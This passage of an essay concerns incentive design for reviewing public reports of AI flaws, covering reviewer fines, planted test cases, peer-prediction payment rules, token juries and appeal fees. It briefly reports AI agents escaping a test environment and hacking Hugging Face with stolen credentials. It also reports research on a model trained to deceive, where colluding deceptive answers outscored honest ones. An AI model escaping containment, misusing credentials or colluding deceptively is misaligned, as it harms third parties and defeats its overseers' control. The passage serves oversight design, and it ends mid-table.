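An AI reporting scheme could copy most of this by having developers pay into a common fund and letting a body outside their control assign reviewers at random. It could also look for the same warning sign. If a bounty rises from $50 to $500 at a certain severity level, an unusually high number of ratings just below that level suggests that reviewers are saving the developer money. Honest reviewers might produce the same pattern, so the scheme would still need independent checks on some of those ratings.

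However, a scheme for reviewers should change the accuracy score to measure *a* and *b* separately. The auditors' score averaged the differences between their readings and the back-checks across pollutants, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Under a similar score, a reviewer who wrongly rejected ten reports and wrongly accepted ten others could get full marks.

### How often to check and how much to fine

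Suppose a reviewer gains *g* from a wrong decision, someone checks the decision with probability *q*, and a reviewer caught cheating loses *F*. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

*qF* > *g*

With a gain of $50 and a 5% chance of a check, the penalty has to exceed $1,000. The table applies the formula to the conflicts described earlier.

| Source of the gain | *g* | Penalty needed if *q* = 5% | Penalty needed if *q* = 20% |
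|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for one verdict | $50 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Half of a $1,000 bounty, from a dishonest reporter | $500 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Platform's lower risk of losing a customer | $600 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Bounty that the developer keeps | $1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

These figures are for checks that always expose a wrong decision. If a check exposes one only 80% of the time, every penalty has to be a quarter higher.

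A freelancer who earns $100 per report can't pay a $10,000 fine, but the threat of losing future work can still deter them. If reviewing pays $20 more per report than they could earn elsewhere in the same time, and they review 1,000 reports a year, dismissal costs them $20,000 in the first year. Good pay strengthens this deterrent, but only if someone also checks the reviewers' work. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

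A developer that judges reports of flaws in its own AI won't fine itself for bad decisions, so an outside body has to hold the money for any fine. The developer could give that body a deposit, which it would lose if independent checks found that it had rejected valid reports. The forfeited deposit should go to the reporters it turned away, or to someone else with no say in the checks.

Honest reviewers also get fined. The careful reviewer in the example makes 29 mistakes in 1,000 reports. With a 5% chance of a check and a $1,000 penalty for each mistake found, the expected loss is $1,450, or about 1.5% of the $100,000 in review fees. A slightly higher fee would cover that loss, but the larger danger is that reviewers will be fined for correct decisions.

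### Second reviews and planted cases

In a blind second review, another person judges the same evidence without knowing the first verdict or the reporter's identity. Hiding the verdict keeps the second reviewer from just agreeing with a colleague, and hiding the reporter's identity prevents favoritism toward well-known reporters. Both reviewers should test the same saved version of the model, since otherwise their verdicts may differ only because the model was updated. The scheme selects cases for second review after the first decision, so the first reviewer can't take extra care with only the cases that will be checked.

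But second reviewers make mistakes too, and when few reports are valid, their wrong reversals can outnumber the right ones. The careful reviewer rejects 941 reports, of which ten are valid. An equally accurate second reviewer who checked all 941 independently would accept eight of the ten valid reports, but also about 19 of the 931 invalid ones. Around 70% of the reversals would be wrong, so a fine for every reversal would mostly punish correct decisions. If a third reviewer had to confirm each reversal, only about 5% of the confirmed ones would be wrong. That figure assumes the three reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they all follow the same unclear guidelines.

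Planted cases avoid this problem because the scheme knows the right answer in advance. They also provide far more information about false rejections than random checks do. In Gujarat, about 44% of back-check readings at plants under the old rules exceeded the limit, so random checks often found a violation. But in the example, a random 5% check covers 50 reports, of which only two or three are valid. Finding 20 valid reports this way would take about 400 second reviews and cost $40,000. Reviewing 20 planted valid reports would cost $2,000, plus the cost of preparing them.

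Twenty planted valid reports are enough to expose a strong bias. A scheme that investigates anyone who rejects eight or more of the 20 would investigate 98% of reviewers who reject 60% of valid reports, but only 3% of those who reject 20%. The planted reports should also include invalid ones, since otherwise a reviewer could pass by accepting anything that looked planted. Someone other than the developer should choose the mixture, because a developer could train its reviewers to reject reports by planting only invalid ones.

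The planted cases could come from old reports that independent experts have already settled, with the names and wording changed. The scheme could also train a flaw into a separate copy of a model, so that the copy recommends the dangerous painkiller dose only when the question is written as dialogue for a play. The public chatbot shouldn't be given this flaw, because a real patient might get the answer. Planted cases are of little use for harms whose right answer is disputed, so a scheme may have to score reviewers against each other there.

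### Planted bugs and how people recognize them

Companies could also plant flaws to motivate reporters. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) argues that a researcher may not bother to search if there might be nothing to find. A planted bug guarantees that at least one prize is available.

In one of their numerical examples, there is a 50% chance that a real bug exists. If it does, each of two researchers has a 50% chance of finding it by searching. The company values the bug at 2 but can promise only 0.5 in prizes, and each researcher's cost of searching is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the company offers the whole budget for the real bug, a researcher joins only when searching costs less than 0.12. If it instead offers about 0.29 for the real bug and 0.21 for a planted one that every searcher will find, researchers join at any cost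 below 0.22. The company's expected gain rises by 26%, from 0.088 to 0.111, even after it pays for the planted bug. With a budget of about 0.94 or more, the planted bug adds nothing, because the prize for the real one can attract enough effort by itself.

The model assumes that one search, at a fixed cost, covers every bug. In practice, a researcher might find the easy planted bug, collect the prize and stop. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest prioritizing reports from people who have found a planted bug, which would help newcomers without a record. The pharmacist, though, would have to look for a planted bug before anyone read her report of a real one.

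If planted bugs pay less than real ones, a company has a reason to claim that an expensive real bug was planted. To prevent this, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment before the search starts. This is a kind of digital seal that hides the details of the planted bug until the company opens it, and then proves that they haven't changed. A notary could hold the details instead. A scheme that tests reviewers could seal each planted case together with its correct verdict, so that nobody could invent a test afterwards to punish an inconvenient reviewer.

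Sealing doesn't stop a reviewer from guessing which cases are plants. A planted report may be unusually tidy, come from an account with no history, or describe a flaw that the live model doesn't have. If reviewers recognize a share *r* of the plants, the condition for deterrence becomes:

*q*(1 − *r*)*F* > *g*

If reviewers recognize 80% of the planted reports, the effective chance of a check falls from 5% to 1%, and the penalty needed to deter a $50 gain rises from $1,000 to $5,000. The measured error rate also becomes misleading. A reviewer who rejects 60% of ordinary valid reports but accepts every valid planted report he recognizes would reject only 12% of the valid planted reports, so he would look better than a careful reviewer who rejects 20%.

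The scheme could make planted test cases harder to spot by paying ordinary reporters to submit them, leaving in the usual typos and missing details, and using each case only once. It should also have second reviewers check some of each reviewer's ordinary cases, then compare the reviewer's accuracy on those with their accuracy on planted cases. A reviewer who does well on planted cases but badly on ordinary ones has probably learned to recognize the tests.

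Uncertainty about where checks might occur can make reports more accurate. Auditors had no reason to expect back-checks at plants under the old rules, but Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that auditors who had recently had one at such a plant reported more accurately at those plants afterwards.

### The auditors that AI companies must hire by December 31

Six AI companies are due to choose and hire their own outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies signed a safety accord with the White House in September, and on December 3 they and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, which include January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor story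 quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, but without the threat of decertification that auditors there faced. The small number of customers makes the conflict of interest worse. An audit firm that works for two of the six companies could lose half its income from this work by upsetting one of them, whereas each Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants.

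The comparison has limits. Large audit firms may have more reputation to lose than the firms in Gujarat did, and the control standards due in January could still add rules on independence. The auditors' task is also to monitor the safety of AI models, which need not include judging reports from the public. But an auditor with access to a company's reporting inbox could re-review a random sample of rejected reports and publish how many the company should have accepted.

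The task force could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all six companies pay into. Strictly random assignment may be impractical if few firms have the expertise, but the task force could rotate a short list of qualified firms on a fixed schedule. A second firm would have to repeat part of the work without notice, because otherwise nobody would know whether the first had simply accepted what the company told it.

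### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside evaluators depend on access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Redwood Research, another outside group, also took part in the assessments.

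In a September 9 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had given the evaluators data for only a limited period, whether it had refused any of their requests, and whether they had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole incident. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter by pointing to the two groups' assessments, among other material, without releasing the logs the office had requested. The letters don't establish that OpenAI hid anything, and the logs may contain details that would help an attacker. But when a company cites an outside assessment instead of releasing its data, it is asking the public to rely on the access the evaluator had.

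An evaluator who sees logs from only a limited period can miss misbehavior, especially if the developer chooses the period. Suppose agents misbehaved on three days out of 30 and the evaluator sees the logs for six of the 30 days. If the six days are random, the evaluator has about a 50% chance of missing all three. If the developer knows when the misbehavior happened and chooses the days, it can leave out all three.

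Evaluators also rely on employees who know which logs exist and how to read them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the Hugging Face investigation.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

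The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. They also wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals may have made other staff afraid to disagree openly about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside.

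The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two accounts could even describe the same events, if Korbak told METR something that he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Whoever is right, if employees think that one misjudged message to an evaluator could end their careers, they will probably volunteer less, and the evaluator may never learn which questions to ask.

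A developer and an evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, on what staff may share. Someone outside the developer's management could rule on doubtful cases within a day or two, so that employees could ask instead of guessing. The agreement should also set the period the logs cover and let the evaluator publish a list of the requests the developer refused, with dangerous details removed. An evaluator would find it easier to publish an embarrassing list if it had several years of guaranteed access that the developer couldn't end early.

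## Paying reviewers for agreement when the right answer is unknown

When some people find a chatbot's joke cruel and others find it harmless, nobody can test reviewers by planting a case with a known answer. A payment scheme can compare a reviewer's verdict only with other reviewers' verdicts. The obvious approach, paying reviewers whenever they agree, fails badly.

Suppose 10% of cases are harmful and careful reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly. Two careful reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two reviewers who answer "harmless" every time without reading anything agree 100% of the time. They earn more than the careful pair and never find any harm. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to fix this using only the reviewers' answers.

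### Subtracting the agreement that chance explains

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a simple correction. Two reviewers get a point if they agree on a case they share. The scheme then subtracts how often they would agree if it compared one reviewer's answers with the other's answers to different cases:

score = agreement on the same case − agreement across unrelated cases

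Careful reviewers answer "harmful" in 18% of cases (9% correctly and 9% by mistake), so their answers to unrelated cases match 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5% of the time. They agree on the same case 82% of the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.705, or about 0.115. The lazy reviewers always agree, on the same case and on unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who answer at random also score zero on average.

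If two reviewers make independent mistakes and a share *h* of cases is harmful, each can expect to score:

2(1 − *a*₁ − *b*₁)(1 − *a*₂ − *b*₂)*h*(1 − *h*)

This score shows a tendency to reject reports that is hard to see in overall accuracy. In the illustrative scheme, where 5% of reports are valid, a careful reviewer paired with careful colleagues scores 0.058, while a reviewer with the same partners who rejects 60% of valid reports scores 0.028.

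Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else reviews carefully and answers honestly, each reviewer does best by doing the same. Economists call this an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium under this rule pays more. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and assumes that reviewers each judge several similar cases, don't know whom the scheme will compare them with, and are right more often than not when they try.

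The scores are noisy. In the first example, paying careful reviewers an average of $100 a case requires a rate of $868 a point. If the scheme compares one unrelated pair of answers for each shared case, every score is 1, 0 or −1, and a careful reviewer has about a 3% chance of earning zero or less over 100 cases. Average scores also shrink when harm is rare. If only 1% of cases are harmful, careful reviewers average 0.013 points a case, and the rate has to rise to about $7,900 a point to keep the $100 average. Instead of raising the rate, the scheme could add planted harmful cases to the queue.

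### What other designs assume

Peer prediction began with Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), whose method needs only one case. The operator turns each reviewer's verdict into a forecast of a colleague's verdict and pays the reviewer based on the forecast's accuracy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that this requires the operator to know in advance how reviewers' impressions correlate.

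In the 10% example, a reviewer who sees harm should expect a 50% chance that a careful colleague also answers "harmful", and one who sees none should expect about 11%. Suppose each answer is treated as the matching forecast, and the reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability of the colleague's verdict under that forecast, plus a constant to keep payments positive. Without the constant, a reviewer who sees harm averages −0.69 by reporting it and −1.16 by hiding it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits the method as the first to make it a strict one without checking the answers. But always answering "harmless" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more, with an average score of −0.12 compared with −0.41 for honest reviewers over all cases.

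Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the operator to know these probabilities. Each reviewer gives a verdict and also predicts what share of reviewers will give each verdict. The verdict earns:

log(actual share giving this verdict / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and reviewers also earn money for accurate predictions. If 30% of reviewers answer "harmful" but the average prediction was 15%, "harmful" earns ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and "harmless" earns ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, even though most reviewers chose "harmless". Reviewers earn more by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect everyone else to underestimate how common it is.

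This method is attractive for disputed harms because it doesn't automatically favor the majority. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but the guarantee requires the number of reviewers per case to grow without limit. A later version works with small panels, but reviewers can earn the maximum under it by agreeing blindly. Reviewers also have to make numerical predictions, which most people do badly.

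*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction to scales with more than two levels, such as severity ratings. When one reviewer rates a flaw 4 out of 5, a colleague is more likely to rate it 3, 4 or 5. If only exact matches earn a point, reviewers can gain by agreeing to report every 5 as a 4.

Shnayder and colleagues' rule, correlated agreement, counts two ratings as a match if they occur together more often than chance. Two reviewers gain a point if their ratings match on a shared "bonus" case, and lose one if one reviewer's rating on a "penalty" case matches the other's rating on a different penalty case. They don't know which cases are which when they rate them. The operator has to know which ratings occur together more often than chance, but not how much more often, and can estimate this from the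 ratings if there are many cases. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies then pays more than honesty, and that rating cases without looking at them pays strictly less.

The extension matters in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given each other on 104 questions. The exact-match rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. However, correlated agreement treats "high" and "critical" as interchangeable if they go together with exactly the same ratings. A reviewer who wanted to please the developer could then report every critical flaw as high without being paid less.

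### Cheap cues, shared mistakes and outside money

All these rules pay reviewers for answers that fit their colleagues' answers, however the reviewers reached them. Suppose reviewers call a report harmful whenever it is longer than is typical. They agree on every shared case and on 50% of unrelated pairs, so they score 0.5, more than four times what careful reviewers earn. If length has nothing to do with harm, a careful reviewer who joins them averages zero, so none of them has a financial reason to start reading the reports.

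*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no general-purpose rule based only on reviewers' answers can avoid this problem in every setting. The operator can't know which pattern of agreement comes from careful reading, so some shortcut could always produce a pattern that pays at least as well for less work. In a harm-reporting scheme, reviewers could judge reports by topic. If reports about weapons are usually valid and reports about rude jokes usually aren't, reviewers can earn money by reading only the titles. The operator can prevent this by drawing the unrelated cases from the same category, but can guard only against shortcuts they have thought of.

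Gao and colleagues propose instead that a trusted expert judge a random share of cases. Reviewers earn a reward for matching the expert on those cases and a flat fee for the rest. Suppose a careful review takes $50 worth of effort and the scheme pays $2,000 a point. If the expert is always right, a careful reviewer averages 0.144 points, or $288, per checked case, while a reviewer who judges by length averages zero. Checking just over 17% of cases therefore makes careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other reviewers do.

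Adding peer prediction makes this worse. If the scheme also paid $2,000 a point for agreement on the unchecked cases, reviewers who all judged by length would earn $1,000 on each one. The scheme would have to check about 77% of cases for careful reading by everyone to pay better. Gao and colleagues count only the checks and ignore the cost of the rewards, which suits students earning grades better than reviewers earning money. They used random checks in a large class over three years and found that they worked, although Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed such checks as too wasteful.

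Paying for agreement can also reward a shared mistake. Suppose half of the harmful cases are in a dialect that most reviewers misunderstand, so they treat those cases like harmless ones. A reviewer who understands the dialect catches nearly twice as much harm but scores only 0.058 when compared with these reviewers, who score 0.061 when compared with each other. The gap is small, but it means that a reviewer who makes the effort to learn the dialect is paid less.

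The theory also assumes that reviewers care about the verdict only because of their pay, as Shnayder and colleagues make clear. That leaves out the conflicts of interest that a harm-reporting scheme most needs to control. At $868 a point, a reviewer who hides a case they believe is harmful loses about $556 on average, but one who upholds a case they believe is harmless loses only about $122, because other reviewers also wrongly uphold enough cases to reduce the expected loss. A dishonest reporter could easily use part of a $1,000 bounty to reimburse the reviewer for that loss.

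### Tests with people and language models

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence of collusion compelling. They also note that one of the successful studies had many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same uninformative one.

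Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, ran a test much closer to harm review. They took paid workers' labels for 3,459 social media comments, five workers per comment, and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4's labels, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a separate set of choices between chatbot answers.

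| Scoring rule | Toxicity labels | Choices between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 60% | 65% |
| Correlated agreement | 89% | 70% |
| Correlated agreement, adjusted for AI answers | 91% | 85% |

Like report length, GPT-4's label is a cue that every reviewer can get with almost no effort. The adjusted rule compares only cases on which GPT-4 gave the operator the same label, so copying that label earns much less. The rule works best if the operator uses the same model as the cheaters. Zhang and colleagues warn that reviewers who read each case and then mix their own opinion with the AI's are much harder to catch. In their results, they also treat all the original workers as honest, though some probably weren't. As AI labels get closer to human ones, careful humans will earn less under the adjusted rule.

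Researchers have also applied peer prediction to the answers of AI models. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small model measures how much one model's answer helps it predict another's:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. Retraining it using scores from a model about 60 times smaller recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. But in one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller scoring model was less vulnerable to this in the same test. Qiu and colleagues call collusion an unsolved problem. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and many judgments about harm are probably more like questions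 in the humanities.

Reviewers usually write reasons as well as verdicts, and a scheme could pay for those too. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring written text, including peer reviews. AI judges agreed best with human ratings, but they were vulnerable to tricks that added no information, such as filler sentences and more extreme wording. The most robust method breaks a colleague's review into statements, has an AI model check which of them the reviewer's text supports, and subtracts the support for statements about an unrelated case. This essentially applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction to text. It discourages padding, but two reviewers with the same blind spot would still support each other's statements.

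### Kleros and the bribe that costs nothing

Some online juries skip the correction for chance and have jurors stake money on matching the majority. Kleros, a dispute service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known example. Its original procedure works as follows:

1. People who want to serve deposit Kleros's own tokens in a court that handles one kind of dispute.
2. Software draws a small jury at random, typically of three. A larger deposit gives a higher chance of selection.
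3. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Some courts make them submit a sealed vote first and reveal it later, so that they can't copy each other.
4. Either side can pay to appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31.
5. Jurors who voted for the final outcome share the fees and part of the deposits of those who didn't.

The designers expect jurors to vote for the truth because each juror expects the others to do so. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack on this kind of system and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack became known as the P + epsilon attack, where P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount.

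Suppose a juror gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $40 otherwise. An attacker who wants a "harmless" verdict promises $51 to any juror who votes "harmless" and ends up in the minority.

| Juror's vote | Majority says "harmful" | Majority says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | Gains $10 | Loses $40 |
| "Harmless", with the attacker's promise | Gains $11 | Gains $10 |

Each juror now earns more by voting "harmless", however the others vote. If every juror reasons this way, "harmless" wins and nobody is in the minority, so the attacker pays nothing. The attacker only has to show that the money is available, for example by locking it in a program that pays out automatically.

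Kleros's main protection is its appeals. With a single jury of three, at most one juror can be in the losing minority, so the attacker risks $51. If juries of three, seven and 15 all vote "harmless" and a final jury of 31 overturns them by 16 votes to 15, the attacker owes $51 to each of 40 jurors, or $2,040 in total. That might deter somebody trying to save a $1,000 bounty, but deterring a developer facing a scandal would take far higher stakes.

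Jurors could also coordinate to take the attacker's money and still reach the right verdict. If 16 of the 31 vote honestly and the other 15 take the bribe, the attacker pays $765 and the verdict is right. But strangers would have to trust each other to vote honestly, which earns each of them a dollar less than taking the bribe. A juror with a small deposit would also lose little if corrupt verdicts made the tokens worthless, as some defenders of token voting say they would.

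Sealed votes don't stop the attack, because the attacker can pay jurors after they reveal their votes. Permanently secret votes would work better, as long as jurors couldn't prove how they voted. A scheme could also pay jurors for giving the right answer on planted cases instead of for matching the majority. The attacker could then no longer threaten jurors with a penalty for dissent, so the attacker's promise would no longer be free.

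### UMA's rulings on Polymarket

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, shows what can happen when voters have other interests. It sends disputed outcomes to a system called UMA. If a proposed outcome is challenged twice, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and fines those who don't.

In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large token holder cast enough votes to sway the result. In *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, Jakobson also blames a flaw in the voting system. That summer, people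 bet $237 million on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit. UMA's voters ruled that he hadn't, though several news outlets had called his outfit a suit. The minerals ruling shows the danger of letting people buy votes, while the suit market's main problem was a badly defined question. A scheme that asks jurors whether an answer is "harmful" without defining harm would lead to similar disputes.

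UMA changed its rules on August 6, 2025, so that only approved parties can propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, 2025). Polymarket can also more easily change the size of proposers' bonds and the time allowed for challenges (Polymarket Guide, *Polymarket's Response*). These changes should reduce careless proposals, but they don't address who votes.

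The voting problem continued. In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. Chepkova (2026) writes in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that the voters were often the same people who had placed the bets. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports Polymarket's reply that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, though Polymarket's founder had called the dispute process "messy" in March. That share amounted to more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026.

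Lopsided votes don't prove much either. In June 2026, UMA's voters upheld "No" with 98.6% of the vote in a market of about $80 million on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May. Mwenda (2026) reports that the company had sold some before the deadline but disclosed it later. The voters may have read the contract correctly. But each of them earned more by siding with the majority, so 98.6% is much weaker evidence than the same share of independent opinions would be.

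An audit by OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security company, covers further changes to the software, including a permanent history of rule clarifications and the addition of a trusted resolver. Only the resolver's settlement records a market's final outcome. An AI reporting scheme should copy the permanent history, because it would show whether anyone had changed the definition of harm after a report arrived.

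### How Sherlock combines votes with a lead judge

Sherlock, the platform whose deposits came up earlier, also runs contests in which security researchers look for bugs in a client's code and share a prize pot. Large contests produce hundreds of reports, so Sherlock has the researchers help judge them. *Community Judging* sets aside about 8% of the pot for this, so a $50,000 contest with 500 reports would have $4,000 for judging, or $8 per report.

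Every judge has a score called signal, with a maximum of 1,000, which determines how much their vote counts. Judges gain signal for correct verdicts, lose it for incorrect ones, and can't take part if it falls below 10. Researchers get their first signal by submitting a valid bug report. Everyone can see the votes as they come in. The reward for a verdict falls as more people vote for it, and a report needs more votes to settle when judges disagree. Judges must attach a comment to each verdict, either their own or one that someone else has written.

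According to Sherlock's *Judging*, a lead judge, who is a senior security expert, reviews the controversial reports after at least two days of voting and must explain every decision. Researchers then have 24 hours to flag mistakes, giving up some of their signal to do so. The lead judge makes the final decisions, and a member of Sherlock's staff steps in only if one is clearly wrong. An older version of the rules, Sherlock's *Real-Time Judging*, had no lead judge and no period for objections. It gave researchers less explanation of the result and let the staff judge settle controversial cases at will.

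Sherlock says that voters often judge 90% of reports accurately within a day. But visible votes can make the crowd much less informative than it looks. In the 10% example, suppose a judge sees harm after one equally careful colleague has voted "harmless". The judge then has only a 10% chance of being right. It makes sense to protect one's score by following the colleague, and every later judge faces the same choice. Lower rewards for later voters reduce this temptation but don't remove it. Hiding the votes until the end would work better.

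The lead judge also looks mainly where judges disagree, so mistakes that all the judges make, because they share a shortcut or a blind spot, will usually go unchecked. Checking a random sample of undisputed reports as well would catch some of these mistakes and give voters the kind of incentive that Gao and colleagues recommend. Researchers who share a fixed pot also have a conflict of interest, because they can gain by rejecting each other's findings. An AI scheme should keep people from judging any contest or category in which they have a claim.

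### Where agreement pay suits AI harm

Most reports of a measurable failure don't require paying reviewers for agreement, because a reviewer can check them by running new questions or consulting a medical reference. For these reports, a scheme should pay reviewers for matching known answers, no matter how many colleagues disagree.

Agreement pay makes the most sense for large numbers of similar, subjective cases, such as judging whether an answer is demeaning or how severe its flattery is. Correlated agreement is probably the best rule for these cases because it handles severity scales and doesn't reward constant answers. Even then, agreement pay should be a modest bonus on top of a flat fee, and experts should check a random share of cases. When a harm affects a particular group, the scheme should compare group members' verdicts mainly with each other, so that nobody loses money for recognizing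 an insult that the rest of the panel missed. Bayesian truth serum could be useful in an occasional large survey of what the public considers acceptable, but it needs too many people for everyday review.

All of these methods work poorly for rare and dangerous reports, such as one about a jailbreak that helps people build biological weapons. There are too few similar cases to estimate how often reviewers would agree by chance, and the evidence is too dangerous to show to a crowd. It would be better to pay a few vetted experts a flat fee and have another expert repeat some of their reviews.

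Token juries are the least suitable. A large AI company could buy more voting power than everyone who reports its flaws combined, and the people most willing to hold the tokens may be those with a stake in the verdicts. Sherlock's system is a better model for large numbers of routine reports, provided that judges can't see each other's votes and nobody can buy signal. Its judges also need to prove that they can recognize a real flaw before voting, which for medical reports would mean recruiting people like the pharmacist.

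## Appeals and how to price them

However a scheme chooses and pays its reviewers, they will reject some valid reports. The careful reviewer in the illustrative scheme (*a* = 20%, *b* = 2%) wrongly rejects ten valid reports, and finding them by reviewing all 941 rejections again would cost $94,100. The scheme can find them for much less through appeals, because reporters often know something the reviewer doesn't. The pharmacist has watched the chatbot give the dangerous dose many times, while someone who invented a claim knows it is false.

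In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Shavell (1995) based a theory of appeals on the losing side's knowledge of whether a decision was likely wrong. A higher tribunal that hears only the cases losers bring can correct mistakes cheaply, so spending on appeals may be better than spending on more careful first decisions. The theory also explains why the loser starts the appeal, since a tribunal that chose its own cases wouldn't know which decisions to suspect.

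### A fee that sorts the appeals

The argument works only if people with bad cases stay away, and a fee can keep them away. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) restates the condition, which in slightly different notation is:

*R*(wrong) > *c* + *f* > *R*(right)

A loser can expect to gain *R*(wrong) by appealing a wrong decision and *R*(right) by appealing a correct one. The loser's own cost of appealing is *c*, and the fee is *f*.

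Suppose the bounty is $1,000, an appeal takes $10 worth of the reporter's time, and the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. A wrongly rejected reporter then has an 80% chance of winning, worth $800, and a rightly rejected one has a 2% chance, worth $20. Without a fee, all 941 rejected reporters profit on average from appealing, but with any fee between $10 and $790, only the ten who were wrongly rejected do. Hearing those ten appeals costs $1,000 and corrects eight mistakes. If the scheme refunds the fee to winners, any fee between about $10 and $3,950 works.

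Edward Schwartz objected to the theory. If the fee deters every bad case, an appeal itself shows that the first decision was wrong, and the judge could reverse it without reading anything. People with bad cases would then start appealing too. Shavell answered that courts would consider it improper for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for reversal. A reporting scheme's designers can prevent the problem more simply by mixing appeals with new reports, so that the second reviewer doesn't know which are which.

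Appeals may also improve the first decisions. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of reversal makes adjudicators decide better, even if few people appeal. For paid reviewers, this works only if they lose something when they are reversed, such as pay or future work. Otherwise, reviewers who expect others to catch their mistakes could become more careless.

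### When reporters don't know whether they are right

Most honest reporters are unsure whether their report is valid, and a rejection should make them less confident that it is. Someone who thought a report had a 50% chance of being valid should lower that to 17% after this reviewer rejects it, which leaves a 15% chance of winning an appeal. With a refundable deposit *f* and a bounty *B*, appealing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above (*c* + *f*) / (*B* + *f*).

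| Appeal deposit | Chance of winning needed | How sure the reporter must have been before the rejection |
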